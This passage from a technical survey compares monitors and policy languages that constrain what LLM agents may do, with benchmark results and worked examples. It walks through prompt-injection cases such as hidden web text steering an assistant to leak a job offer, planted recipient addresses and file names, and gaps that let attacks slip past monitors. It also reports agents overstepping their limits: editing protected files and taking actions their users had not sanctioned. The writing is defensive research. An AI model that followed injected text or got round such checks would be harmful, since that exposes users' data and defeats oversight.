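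Five runs of one attack on a small model are too few to estimate how often models obey such text. They are better evidence about the monitor, because its refusals follow from the rules and don't vary with the model. Only the last of the three policies depends on what has reached the agent's context. The other two rely on a clearance assigned in advance, and they also stopped the leak, so a company whose secrets are clearly labelled may not need an event graph to protect them. The graph is useful if the same agent must also write to outsiders when it has read nothing sensitive.

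### Customer service

A much larger study used 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. Palumbo and colleagues ran each task four times with FORGE and four times without it, using Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Every agent received the company's policy in prose. In the runs with FORGE, the monitor also enforced several dozen Datalog rules for each domain.

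Many of these rules depend on earlier events. The agent may not cancel a reservation it hasn't looked up, and it may not add checked bags unless the customer has asked for them. Cancelling also requires one of several grounds, such as the booking having been made within the past 24 hours.

FORGE raised the average success rate on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. Dividing the results by whether FORGE ever refused a call shows where the gain came from. Each pair in this table is one task with one model:

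| | Pairs | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Airline, at least one refusal** | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% | +31.1 |
| **Airline, no refusal** | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.0 |
| **Retail, at least one refusal** | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% | +8.3 |
| **Retail, no refusal** | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% | −0.7 |

The 33 airline pairs with a refusal make up 22% of the 150 pairs, so their 31.1-point gain accounts for the whole average gain of 6.8 points, as one would expect if the monitor helps by stopping particular mistakes. Of the 93 airline calls that FORGE refused, 42 were cancellations that the agent hadn't shown to be allowed, and 22 would have added bags nobody had requested. Either mistake can leave the airline's database in the wrong state and cause the task to fail. When FORGE refuses a call, it prevents the change and reports what is missing to the agent.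 Of the 68 airline runs with a refusal, 52 succeeded.

Sorting pairs by what happened in the monitored runs could distort the comparison, but probably not in FORGE's favour. It selects pairs in which the agent happened to attempt something forbidden in the run that FORGE monitored, which should make those runs look worse.

The benefit depends on how often a model breaks the rules in the first place. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5% on airline tasks and Claude from 78.5% to 86.0%. Gemini, which had refusals on only two tasks, slipped from 82.5% to 81.0%. Newer models that follow prose policies better would gain less. (The February version of the paper reported a rise from 48% to 93% on this benchmark. The current, smaller gains cover all of its airline and retail tasks.)

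Success rates also miss some violations, because the benchmark mostly checks the final state of the database. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before identifying the customer, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those runs still received full marks.

### Approvals and the order of steps

A rule can also permit an action only if a particular event has already happened. In MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes, one agent queries the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. Palumbo and colleagues required that agent to obtain a supervisor's approval first, and to act for a user with the right role. The rule follows only edges within the agent's current session, so an approval from a previous session, or one given to another agent, doesn't count.

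They ran three questions five times each with GPT-4.1. The 15 runs without FORGE contained 40 unapproved accesses, and the 15 runs with it contained none. The system answered correctly in every run. With FORGE, the mean time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, about 13%, and the mean cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

Most of that extra time was spent because, in each new session, the agent tried the database, was refused, asked for approval and tried again. Code that requested approval at the start of each session could presumably avoid much of the delay. The label data are public, so the 40 accesses exposed nothing secret. The study tests whether a monitor can enforce a workflow across several agents without making their answers worse, and the monitor did so on these three questions.

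A trial with the programming agent in VS Code Copilot Chat shows why the graph matters for such workflows. The agent may not publish code until security scans have passed every recent edit. A scan covers an edit only if a path in the graph leads from the edit to the scan. If the agent edits code after a passing scan, that scan doesn't cover the new edit, so FORGE blocks publication. The agent can't satisfy the rule by claiming that a scan passed, because the rule uses the scanner's own output.

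### Paths between labelled components

SEAgent, which Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, introduced in January, also records how information moves. Its graph connects users, agents, tools and databases, and somebody labels the agents, tools and databases in advance. A policy names a path and a condition on the labels. This one, whose stated goal is "deny", stops personal data from leaving by email:

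```
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:send_email
```

The star stands for anything between the two tools. The policy applies only if tool A has the privacy label "personal" and the sensitivity label "high". If read_file has both labels, SEAgent blocks Ana's attacked email, but it also blocks an email that quotes her shopping list, because the labels apply to the tool, not the file. A policy author can narrow the rule by matching the tool's arguments, such as the file name, but has to know in advance which files are sensitive. FORGE can label each result separately.

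Another policy denies sensitive write operations after a tool has returned unfiltered outside content. If send_email counts as such an operation, this policy blocks Ana's ordinary errand, because the agent always reads a web page before emailing a summary of it.

The two systems also resolve conflicts between rules differently. In FORGE, a denial overrides a permission. SEAgent checks the most specific policy first, stops at the first match and allows the action if nothing matches. Under some policies, SEAgent asks the user, who can choose to always allow a pattern. SEAgent then adds a specific permission that takes priority. If Ana does this for emails sent after the agent reads a web page, the new permission also covers later emails triggered by hidden text on another page, unless the permission also restricts the arguments.

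SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero. Ji and colleagues used another benchmark, API-Bank, to test its effect on legitimate work. It raised no false alarms on tasks with one or two tools, and two false alarms on longer tasks. Both false alarms came from Wikipedia, which they had labelled as unfiltered. They suggest that a real deployment could label it as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so trusting it would remove the false alarms but also reopen a path for attackers.

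### Older rules for agents, and rules over sequences

Palumbo and colleagues believe that FORGE is the first framework to combine expressive declarative policies, influence tracking and deterministic enforcement for multi-agent systems. The claim is plausible only if read narrowly. Rei was applying logical policies to software agents in 2002, and KAoS dates from the same period. SEAgent tracked influence between agents and enforced fixed policies a month before FORGE appeared. FORGE's comparison table omits all three.

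In Rei, agents' messages could change who held which right, whereas FORGE also records what each action may have been based on. FORGE also lets an author define new recursive relations, such as influence within one session, while SEAgent's notation for paths is fixed. FORGE's most defensible claim to novelty is its use of general Datalog over an event graph to decide what language-model agents may do while they run.

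Other recent systems treat history as a sequence. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls, and a new call may run only if it and the calls before it form the start of a permitted sequence. If Ana's policy permitted only read_page followed by send_email, the monitor would block the attack at read_file, before the assistant received the secret. *LEANGUARD* (2026) has operators such as "once" and "since", each with a time window, so a rule could require that Ana approved the recipient in the last ten minutes. *VIGIL* (2026) can require two steps to involve the same value, so that an approval for Ben doesn't count for Carl.

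Sequences are convenient for deadlines and rate limits. FORGE has no built-in notion of time, and Palumbo and colleagues list temporal operators as a possible extension. A graph works better when agents run side by side. Suppose a payroll agent opens a salary file a minute before Ana's assistant emails Ben. A rule over one shared log that forbids email after any read of secret data would block the assistant's email. In the graph, no path leads from the salary file to the email, so opening the file is no reason to block it.

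### When every earlier message counts as an influence

Within one conversation, FORGE's graph loses much of that advantage. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to summarise a web page, then asks it a question about her job offer, and later asks it to email Ben that she is running five minutes late. If the page and the offer are still in the model's input, the graph has edges from both to the email. Rule 5 then blocks the email, although neither the page nor the offer had anything to do with it.

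Even Ana's own instruction at noon counts as tainted, because FORGE records a user's new message as depending on the latest message that user received. Palumbo and colleagues admit that this convention isn't a true causal claim. Having Ana approve a text may not help either. If the original page is still in the model's input, the next call also depends directly on that page, so it is still tainted. On AgentDojo, an agent completed 83.7% of legitimate tasks without FORGE, and 33.2% when FORGE enforced a policy that refused consequential calls after any untrusted text.

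One remedy is to clear the history more often. SEAgent clears both its graph and the agents' context after they finish each user request. Ji and colleagues explain that it must clear both. If it kept the graph, a web search made for one request would count against a later, unrelated request for a photo. If it cleared only the graph, a web page could leave an instruction in the context telling the agents to grant location access at the next request, and nothing would connect that instruction to the page.

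Because users refer back to earlier work, a separate language model picks out the relevant old entries. SEAgent copies these unchanged into the new context and restores their connections in the graph. Picking too many entries brings back the false alarms, while picking too few leaves the agent without something it needs.

Labels can also be attached to individual files instead of the whole conversation. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the file system and uses the command's system calls to work out what it does. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because copying gave the report the inventory's label. The model never receives the inventory's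 contents, so the copying doesn't taint the agent's context, and the agent can still upload other files.

Tether still can't track information within a single command, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, it treats information as having passed between them. On two benchmarks of programming and administration tasks, it blocked all 344 attacked runs in which it could trace and model every action. It also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 17 of the 74, a command such as a search through the whole disk had opened secret files, and Tether couldn't determine whether the agent had used their contents. Most of the others involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't called for, which a company might want to stop anyway.

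Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack and the monitor stops 4.7% of the rest, it interrupts about 47 harmless runs for each attack it catches.

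## Writing the rules and checking that they say what was meant

FORGE reliably enforces the policy it is given, even if that policy is wrong. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the monitor can't supply a condition the policy omits. The person who knows what the agent should do can seldom write the rules. Ana can ask for a summary of a web page, but few people in her position could write Datalog rules about tainted events. Christodorescu and colleagues expect that software will have to predict an agent's permissions from the user's request. They want policy languages that support formal reasoning, so that software can work out how each new rule changes what the agent may do.

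### What people write when they instruct agents

Programmers already write rules for agents in ordinary prose. Many software projects contain a file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which a programming agent reads before it starts work. In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined public AI-agent projects that were active in 2026. They found rules about order, such as running the tests before committing a change, in 90% of the projects, and nested conditions, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official service, in over 40%. They don't report how many projects they examined or how they decided what counted as a rule about order, so the 90% is hard to judge.

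*ActPlane* includes a better-documented study of 64 popular projects, whose files contained 2,116 statements. Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. In 81% of the projects, at least one rule depended on several events, which is close to the FAVA figure. But such rules made up only 16% of the 1,361 rules, so a typical project has a few of them among many simpler ones. Another 29% concerned a single command, file access or network connection, and 38% required looking inside files. The remaining 17% concerned reasoning or style, which a monitor of actions could not enforce.

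Only 26.4% of the rules that a monitor could check named everything the monitor would need. "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, doesn't give the command that runs the tests. Among rules that depend on several events, 95% lacked some detail about the project or the current task.

A rule in such a file may have no enforcement behind it. For *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) collected 870 security instructions from 481 CLAUDE.md files. Only about 4% to 16% corresponded to a control built into Claude Code, depending on how close the match had to be. "Do not run rails credentials" corresponds to a setting that blocks one command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no counterpart, because the built-in controls can't read what a commit contains. The two rules look alike, so a developer can't easily tell which one the software could enforce. Yan searched for words such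 as "must" and "never", which found about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of files, so the percentages apply only to rules phrased that way. The rules also all come from software projects, and programmers are better placed than Ana to write precise ones.

### From prose to a constraint

FAVA is also a system for enforcing such rules, and it shows where the translation tends to fail. It works in four steps:

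1. A language model reads the task and the instructions and fills in a form. The form lists the purpose, the things to protect, the actions, the obligations and the destinations, each with the passage that supports it.
2. Ordinary code turns the form into a graph of sources, tool calls and destinations, much like FORGE's graph of events.
3. An SMT solver checks the graph. This is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and gives an example if they can.
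4. A gateway allows or blocks the action. As the agent works, the gateway adds new events to the graph and repeats the check.

The rule about tests becomes *A*[*v*, commit] ⇒ Seen(*t*, *v*). This means step *v* may have permission to commit only if an earlier step recorded *t*, the fact that the tests passed.

The solver's answer is correct for the graph it receives. But in one test project, the model missed the instructions about testing, so the graph contained no testing constraint and FAVA allowed the action.

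Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases, and it made the right decision in 90.5% of them. It stopped 98.9% of the actions it should have stopped but allowed only 57.7% of the harmless ones. Even 57.7% overstates how well it handles harmless actions in ordinary prose tasks, since it allowed only 3 of 72 in the two test sets made up of such tasks. It decided 500 of those sets' 576 cases correctly, while blocking everything would have been correct in 504. FAVA refuses so many harmless actions partly because it blocks whatever the model classifies as sensitive or ambiguous, even if the solver finds no violation. It made no mistakes on the other 225 cases, but in 190 of them the benchmark supplied the evidence of what the agent had done.

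### Where the rules can come from

Rules can come from an administrator, from a model that translates a written policy, from a model that writes a policy for each task, or from a model that keeps revising the policy while the agent works. These sources differ in whom the user has to trust and in how much an attacker can reach:

| Source of the rules | Who or what has to get them right | What an attacker's text could influence |
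|---|---|---|
| Administrator | The administrator | The agent's calls, but not the rules |
| Translation of a written policy | The policy's author, the model and any reviewer | The rules, if the attacker can edit the document |
| Policy for each task | The model and the developer who chooses its input | The agent's calls, and the rules if that input isn't clean |
| Revision during the task | The model and whoever approves wider permissions | Proposed revisions, including some that take effect automatically |

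An administrator doesn't know Ana's task, so the rules have to allow whatever any employee might reasonably need. Palumbo and colleagues accept such broad permissions in FORGE so that no model writes policy while the agent is running. FORGE can use a model to translate a written policy, but only before the agent starts. Company policies are hard for outsiders to edit, but a public project's instruction file is an easier target because strangers routinely propose changes to the project.

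*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, which writes a new policy for every task. A model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and anything else the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's address list, but never web pages or the text of emails. For each tool, the model decides whether the agent may use it, writes patterns that the arguments must match, and gives a reason in plain language. Ordinary code then checks the agent's calls against the patterns.

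The hidden text on Ana's page therefore can't change her policy, but it can still make the agent do anything the policy allows. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a manipulated agent could combine individually permitted actions into a harmful sequence. A policy that let the assistant read Ana's files and email Ben would also let it leak her job offer. The developer may also trust the wrong input. Conseca's prototype trusts file names, so if Ana saves attachments under the names their senders chose, a sender can use a file name to pass text to the model that writes her policy.

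A generated rule can also fail to enforce the reason given for it. In the published example, Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The model's stated reason is that replies must go to people on her work address list, but the rule only checks that the address contains "@work.com", so it would accept ben@work.com.example.net. The rule also requires the word "urgent" in the subject of the reply, which the agent writes itself, and doesn't check whether the original email was urgent. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to confirm that reasons and rules match.

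In Tsai and Bagdasarian's trial, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 tasks with Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and 14.0 with no policy. Unlike the fixed policy, Conseca blocked a planted request to forward security emails whenever the user's task didn't call for it. The trial used invented tasks and one attack, so it shows only that the idea can work. Tsai and Bagdasarian also acknowledge that Conseca can't predict what the agent will need if the user asks it to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, because the model that writes the policy isn't allowed to read the email.

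### Letting a model revise the rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles such tasks by letting a model propose policy changes as the agent learns more. A change is an expansion if the new policy allows any tool call that the old one didn't, and otherwise a narrowing. An SMT solver checks for such a call. Narrowings take effect immediately, while expansions need approval from a person or from rules set up in advance.

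Suppose Ana's policy allows email only to Ben, and the hidden text causes the model to add a stranger's address to it. The solver finds a call to send_email that the old policy would have blocked, so the change needs approval before it takes effect. The same check catches almost any mistake by the model that would give the agent a new permission.

However, the guarantee covers only the size of the set. For example, Ana's request to email whoever the web page lists as the contact needs an initial policy that allows any recipient. After reading the page, the model may sensibly narrow the policy to the address it found. If an attacker planted that address, Progent still applies the change automatically because it is a narrowing. The agent gains no new permissions, but it can now email only the attacker's address.

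On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time with no defence and 1.0% with Progent. Progent approved every expansion automatically in the runs that produced the 1.0% figure, so it is little evidence of the value of asking a person. Most of the improvement came from the first policy, which alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so few changes would need a person's approval. But the reviewer's job in that test was to remove bad rules, whereas Ana would be trying to get an email sent.

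Progent also accepts fixed rules that apply to every task. If a company's rules have the highest priority, a call they forbid stays forbidden whatever the model proposes. Shi and colleagues state a stronger guarantee, that the combined policy never allows a call that the fixed rules don't allow. Their algorithm doesn't provide this, because it applies the model's policy to any call that the fixed rules don't cover.

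The rules that an agent writes for itself in *ActPlane* can only add to the restrictions in place when it started. An attacker who controls the agent can make those rules useless but can't loosen the earlier restrictions.

### One sentence about Ana's mail

Suppose Ana's instruction is "My assistant may email only people I have named." A model translates it into Datalog, using request(A, U, R) to mean that agent A, working for user U, asks to email R:

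```
(1) allow(A, U, R) :- request(A, U, R), contact(U, R).
(2) allow(A, U, R) :- request(A, U, R), named(U, R).
```

Rule 2 looks right. Rule 1 comes from the model's assumption that assistants normally write to people in the user's contacts. Ana has named Ben, and her contacts include both Ben and Carl:

| Recipient | What Ana meant | Rules 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | allow | allow |
| Carl | refuse | **allow** |
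| A stranger | refuse | refuse |

A quick test with Ben and a stranger would find nothing wrong. The translation has lost the word "only", because an "allow" rule can add a permission but can't limit what other rules permit. One remedy is to delete rule 1 and refuse by default. The other is to add a prohibition:

```
(3) deny(A, U, R) :- request(A, U, R), not named(U, R).
```

Since denials override permissions, the assistant can no longer write to Carl. Rule 3 also keeps working if a colleague later adds another broad permission.

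Palumbo and colleagues recommend two checks on a translated policy. Coverage means that every requirement in the text has at least one rule, and faithfulness means that every rule has a basis in the text. Rule 1 fails the faithfulness check because Ana didn't mention her contacts. The result of the coverage check depends on how the reviewer divides Ana's sentence. If the reviewer treats it as one requirement, rule 2 seems to cover it. If the reviewer splits it into "may email people I have named" and "may email nobody else", the second part clearly has no rule.

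Neither check is a proof, and both rely on the relations meaning what they are supposed to mean. If the software wrongly records named(ana, carl), the three rules pass both checks and still allow an email to Carl.

### Questions that software can answer about a policy

Software can check rules written in a formal language for some mistakes without information about what the author meant. It can list requests that one rule allows and another denies. Rules 1 and 3 conflict over Carl, for instance, and a person can then decide whether that is an intended exception or an error. Software can also find redundant rules. If *C* means that the recipient is a contact and *N* means that Ana named the recipient, rules 1 to 3 together permit a request exactly when (*C* or *N*) and *N*. This is equivalent to *N*, so rule 1 has no effect when rule 3 is present.

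An administrator may also want to know who could email someone outside the company. With today's facts, this is an ordinary Datalog query. The administrator enters a trial request for every agent, user and outside address, and the engine returns the ones it would permit. Who could *ever* do so is a different question, because the facts will change. Ana may name an outsider tomorrow, so the answer under these rules is every agent whose user can name people. Software that answers such questions has to consider all possible facts. Palumbo and colleagues caution that such analyses aren't always complete for recursive policies.

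Cedar has no recursive rules, so its policies can be analysed exactly. According to *How We Built Cedar*, a tool translates two sets of policies into logical formulas and uses a solver to look for a request, along with the data it refers to, that one set allows and the other doesn't. The administrator gets any such request as a concrete counterexample, and if none exists, the two sets always agree. Comparing a Cedar version of rules 1 and 2 with policies that express what Ana meant would produce a recipient like Carl, who is in her contacts but whom she hasn't named. Cutler and colleagues describe the encoding as sound, complete and decidable, so the solver's results include no false differences and miss no real ones, and an algorithm exists that can always settle the question.

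The comparison needs a correct policy, which Ana doesn't have. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) builds a substitute before a model writes the policy. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves a short formal statement for each sentence of the requirements. Software combines these statements into a floor *L*, the requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling *U*, all the requests it may allow. A policy that allows the set *S* passes if *L* ⊆ *S* ⊆ *U*. For Ana's sentence, *L* and *U* both contain exactly the requests to people she has named. Rules 1 and 2 allow everything in *L* but also allow requests outside *U*, so the model would get Carl's case back with an instruction to tighten the policy. The model can't change *L* or *U*.

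The reviewer still has to catch mistakes in the vocabulary. In the paper's example, a musician lets members of her band download her new album. If the model gives users a role called "band member", members of any band can download it. Every later check uses the same vocabulary, so none can detect the error.

Vatsa and colleagues prepared reference policies for 200 requirements and tested AutoCedar on them. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200, so 19 policies passed their own checks but still differed from the reference. In those 19 cases, about one in ten of those finished, the solver had verified the policy against a target that was wrong or too loose.

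### Whether a permission could ever leak

Administrators and users also change who holds which permissions, and agents can pass theirs on. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied Lampson's access matrix together with commands that alter it. A command tests whether certain permissions are present. If they are, it can add or remove permissions and create or delete principals and resources. One command might be:

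```
command share(X, Y, Account)
  if owner in A[X, Account]
  then enter send into A[Y, Account]
```

They asked whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a particular permission into a cell that lacked it. They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system of commands. The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape. Each principal stands for one square of the tape, and permissions record the symbol on the square, which square comes next and which square the machine is reading. The commands carry out the machine's steps, and creating a principal lengthens the tape. The particular permission appears only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could answer the question for every system could therefore also determine whether any program will stop, which Turing had proved impossible.

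The result concerns all the tables that could arise in future. It doesn't affect single decisions, since looking up a cell or running a Datalog query always finishes. Some systems can still be easy to analyse. If nobody can create principals or resources, there are only finitely many possible tables, and a program can in principle check them all. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. But many agent systems start a helper agent and give it a permission in the same command, which makes two changes, so the algorithm doesn't cover them.

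Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005), in *Beyond Proof-of-Compliance*, restricted the language instead. Each principal in their family of languages defines roles, and a role can take in the members of someone else's role:

```
Mail.sender ← Ana.helper
Ana.helper  ← Assistant
```

The analyst states which roles can change. Suppose the mail company won't change its own line, but Ana can add anyone she likes to "helper". To find out who could ever send mail, the software assumes the worst case, in which "helper" contains everybody, and evaluates the rules once. It finds that anybody could. If Ana can't add helpers either, only the assistant could. One evaluation is enough because the languages have no "not", so a new statement can never take a permission away, and the worst case covers every possible future. A program can answer most of the questions studied in polynomial time. It takes longer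 to establish that one role will always contain another, such as that everyone who can send mail will always be an employee, and the time needed increases as the language becomes more expressive.

Rule 3 of Ana's policy uses "not", so this method doesn't cover it. Rule 2 alone, with refusal as the default, expresses the same sentence without "not". Using Rule 2 alone is better for a company that needs to know who could ever send mail in Ana's name, but Rule 3 is better if the company is more worried that somebody will add a careless permission later.

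## Combining advance grants with checks on request

Whichever rules Ana's company writes, it also has to decide when to apply them. Advance grants can be changed gradually into checks on request, and vice versa. If tokens last only two seconds, the authorisation server has to approve nearly every call. If Google's Zanzibar used the same copy of its access lists for an hour, instead of one a few seconds old, its checks would behave much like an hour-long token.

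Some products already combine the two methods. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that two programming agents, Copilot CLI and Codex, let the user approve either a single action or a broader permission that lasts for the session or longer. Approving a single action is a check on request, while the broader permission is an advance grant for later actions, even though a request prompts it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" choices save the user from prompts but silently widen what the agent may do.

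The timing of a permission is independent of its scope. On Monday, Ana could approve exactly one email to Ben for the assistant to send on Friday, which is an early but narrow permission. She could also give a broad permission late, by clicking "always allow" a second before the email leaves. The narrow permission prevents the assistant from emailing a stranger, however early she gives it. Deciding late lets her account for recent changes, such as Ben leaving the company on Wednesday.

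### A broad token with a rule check on each call

The simplest combination requires no changes to the mail service. Ana approves an ordinary OAuth scope for sending mail, and a gateway holds the token. When the assistant calls send_email, the gateway checks the call against her policy and attaches the token only if the policy allows it. FORGE can work this way because its monitor can add a credential to a web request after approving it.

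If *G* is the set of requests the token permits and *P*ₜ is the set the policy allows at time *t*, a request goes through only if it is in both sets (*G* ∩ *P*ₜ). A mistake in the rules can't give the agent access to Ana's calendar, because the mail token doesn't cover it. An overly broad scope does little harm as long as the rules are right. But if the agent can get the token, for instance by reading it from a file, it can bypass the rules, because the mail service doesn't enforce them.

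Claude Code's auto mode also applies advance permissions before it checks a request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead immediately, while a language model checks riskier actions. The user's own standing permissions still apply, unless they are broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run. For example, auto mode ignores a rule that allows every Python command, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never be checked.

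The model that judges the actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

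### A permission issued for one call

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues a permission when the agent needs it and lets it expire almost at once. In their banking policy, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A wrapper around the tools sends each proposed call to a policy engine, along with a purpose that the model has picked from a fixed list. The engine issues a signed token only if all of these hold:

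1. The system hasn't locked the agent out after earlier refusals.
2. The policy covers the tool.
3. Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, don't come solely from untrusted text.
4. The policy accepts the stated purpose for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds any permissions that must come first. For a payment, it must have permission to look up the balance.
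7. The new permission wouldn't complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.

A gateway then verifies the token and forwards the call. If Ana's mail worked this way, the engine would find Ben's address in her request and issue a token for one email. The fake invoice would still get through, because Ben is a permitted recipient and the model could generate an acceptable statement of purpose.

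The protection comes mainly from the conditions that the engine checks before it issues anything, and less from the short lifetime. In a small test with planted instructions, a version with only time limits and call limits let eight calls through before its budget ran out, while the full system blocked all three malicious calls.

The published list of a token's contents includes the action, the resource and the purpose, but not the recipient. Protection against a changed recipient therefore depends on the wrapper forwarding the same call that the engine approved. Faramesh's fingerprints address this risk directly. A single refusal can also block an agent's payments for a long time. Each refusal multiplies the agent's trust score by 0.7, and each normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. An agent that starts at 0.8 drops to 0.56 after one refusal. The example policy requires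 0.8 for a payment, so the agent would need 79 normal results before it could pay anyone again. An attacker who wanted only to stop payments could plant text that provokes a refusal.

Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo's 949 attacked cases and on 1,054 from another benchmark, InjecAgent:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | Utility under attack, without → with | Change in utility with no attack |
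|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% | −2.0 points |

These are good results for a small loss of utility, but the policies had gaps despite the zeros. The same AgentDojo policies let 5.1% of attacks through with GPT-4o. Some of those attacks only needed the agent to write something in its reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a source that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The gaps remained with GPT-5.4, but these particular attacks didn't get the model to exploit them. Suresh and Gao ran each configuration once and leave attacks designed against their system for future work.

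People wrote AgentCap's policies by hand after reading descriptions of the tools and the tasks, while a model writes Progent's policies for each task. With GPT-4o and no attack, AgentCap completed 78.4% of AgentDojo's tasks and Progent completed 68.0%. Their attack success rates were about the same. Part of AgentCap's advantage may come from its policy writers knowing what kind of tasks to expect.

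### A proof that the service only verifies

When a Datalog engine decides that the assistant may email Ben, it has to find the facts and rules that lead to allow(assistant, ben). Checking such an argument is easier than finding it, so a service can ask the requester to supply the argument. The assistant's program would send these lines with its request:

| Line | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
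| 1 | acts_for(assistant, ana) | Ana's signature |
| 2 | named(ana, ben) | signature of Ana's mail program |
| 3 | reports_to(ana, ben) | signature of the personnel department |
| 4 | chain(ana, ben) | rule 1 and line 3 |
| 5 | allow(assistant, ben) | rule 3 and lines 1, 2 and 4 |

The mail service verifies three signatures and checks that lines 4 and 5 apply the rules correctly, which requires neither a Datalog engine nor the personnel database. Kolovski, Katz and colleagues, in *Towards a Policy-Aware Web*, proposed this arrangement for sharing calendars and photographs. They argue that the service's owner then has to trust much less software, and that anyone can audit the justification later. A bug in the program that searches for proofs can cause a refusal, but it can't make the service accept an invalid proof.

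A valid proof can still start from a false premise. In one example, a policy admits people who have an email address at a certain laboratory, and a dishonest requester gives someone else's address. The reasoning is correct, so the service has to check separately that the address belongs to the requester, for instance by sending it a message that the requester must answer. The prototype didn't test the main idea, because its server still did most of the reasoning and users logged in with ordinary accounts.

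Rules with "not" work poorly in this design, because no collection of signed facts can prove that nobody has recorded left_company(ben). The service has to look this up or accept a recent signed statement that Ben is an employee. Such a statement is itself a small advance grant, so it may be out of date.

Speed is a weak reason to use proofs when the rules are plain Datalog, since an engine can often decide a request in under a millisecond. Proofs are more useful when the reasoning that justifies a request is hard to find. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires a proof that a call will preserve an agreed condition for every result the tool's specification allows. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes proofs that don't reveal the private facts they rely on. Ana's company could use one to show the mail service that Ben is in her reporting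 chain without revealing the chain. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), the proof sets the maximum authority the system may issue. A later approval can reduce that authority but not increase it, even if a tired reviewer approves carelessly.

### Asking for the missing credentials

A requester needs a service's rules to build a proof, but Koshutanski and Massacci (2008), in *Interactive Access Control for Autonomic Systems*, consider it unrealistic to expect services to publish them. Without the rules, an honest requester that is refused doesn't know what to do next. In the paper's design, the service works out which missing credentials would be enough and asks the requester for them.

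Deciding a request from known facts is deduction. Abduction is the reverse, in which the service starts from the desired conclusion and looks for facts that would produce it. Let *P* be the policy together with the facts already known, *r* the request, and *H* the set of facts the service may ask for. The service looks for a set *E* such that:

- *E* is a subset of *H*
- *r* follows from *P* and *E* together
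- *P* and *E* don't contradict each other
- no smaller set would do

Suppose the assistant requests permission to email Dana, Ben's manager, under the company's reporting-chain rules. The service has a record that the assistant acts for Ana and can derive chain(ana, dana), so the only missing fact is named(ana, dana). Ordinary program code prompts Ana to confirm that she wants to write to Dana. If she confirms, the code adds that fact and the email goes out.

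The rules offer another solution. If the assistant also acted for Ben, and Ben had named Dana, the same email would be allowed on his behalf. That solution needs two new facts instead of one, so a service that prefers the fewest facts asks about Ana. The outcome also depends on what the service may ask for. Here it may ask only whom a user has named:

| Recipient | Missing facts that would be enough | Response |
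|---|---|---|
| Ben | none | allow |
| Dana | named(ana, dana) | ask Ana |
| A stranger | named(ana, stranger), and a reporting fact that puts the stranger in Ana's chain | refuse without asking |

Koshutanski and Massacci control these questions with a separate disclosure policy, mainly to protect privacy. In an example they take from earlier work, a clinic opens a patient's record to the patient or to a licensed social worker who has the patient's permission. If the clinic told every caller that a social worker's licence would help, callers could infer that the patient has mental or emotional problems. The clinic therefore mentions the licence only to people who have proved that they work there.

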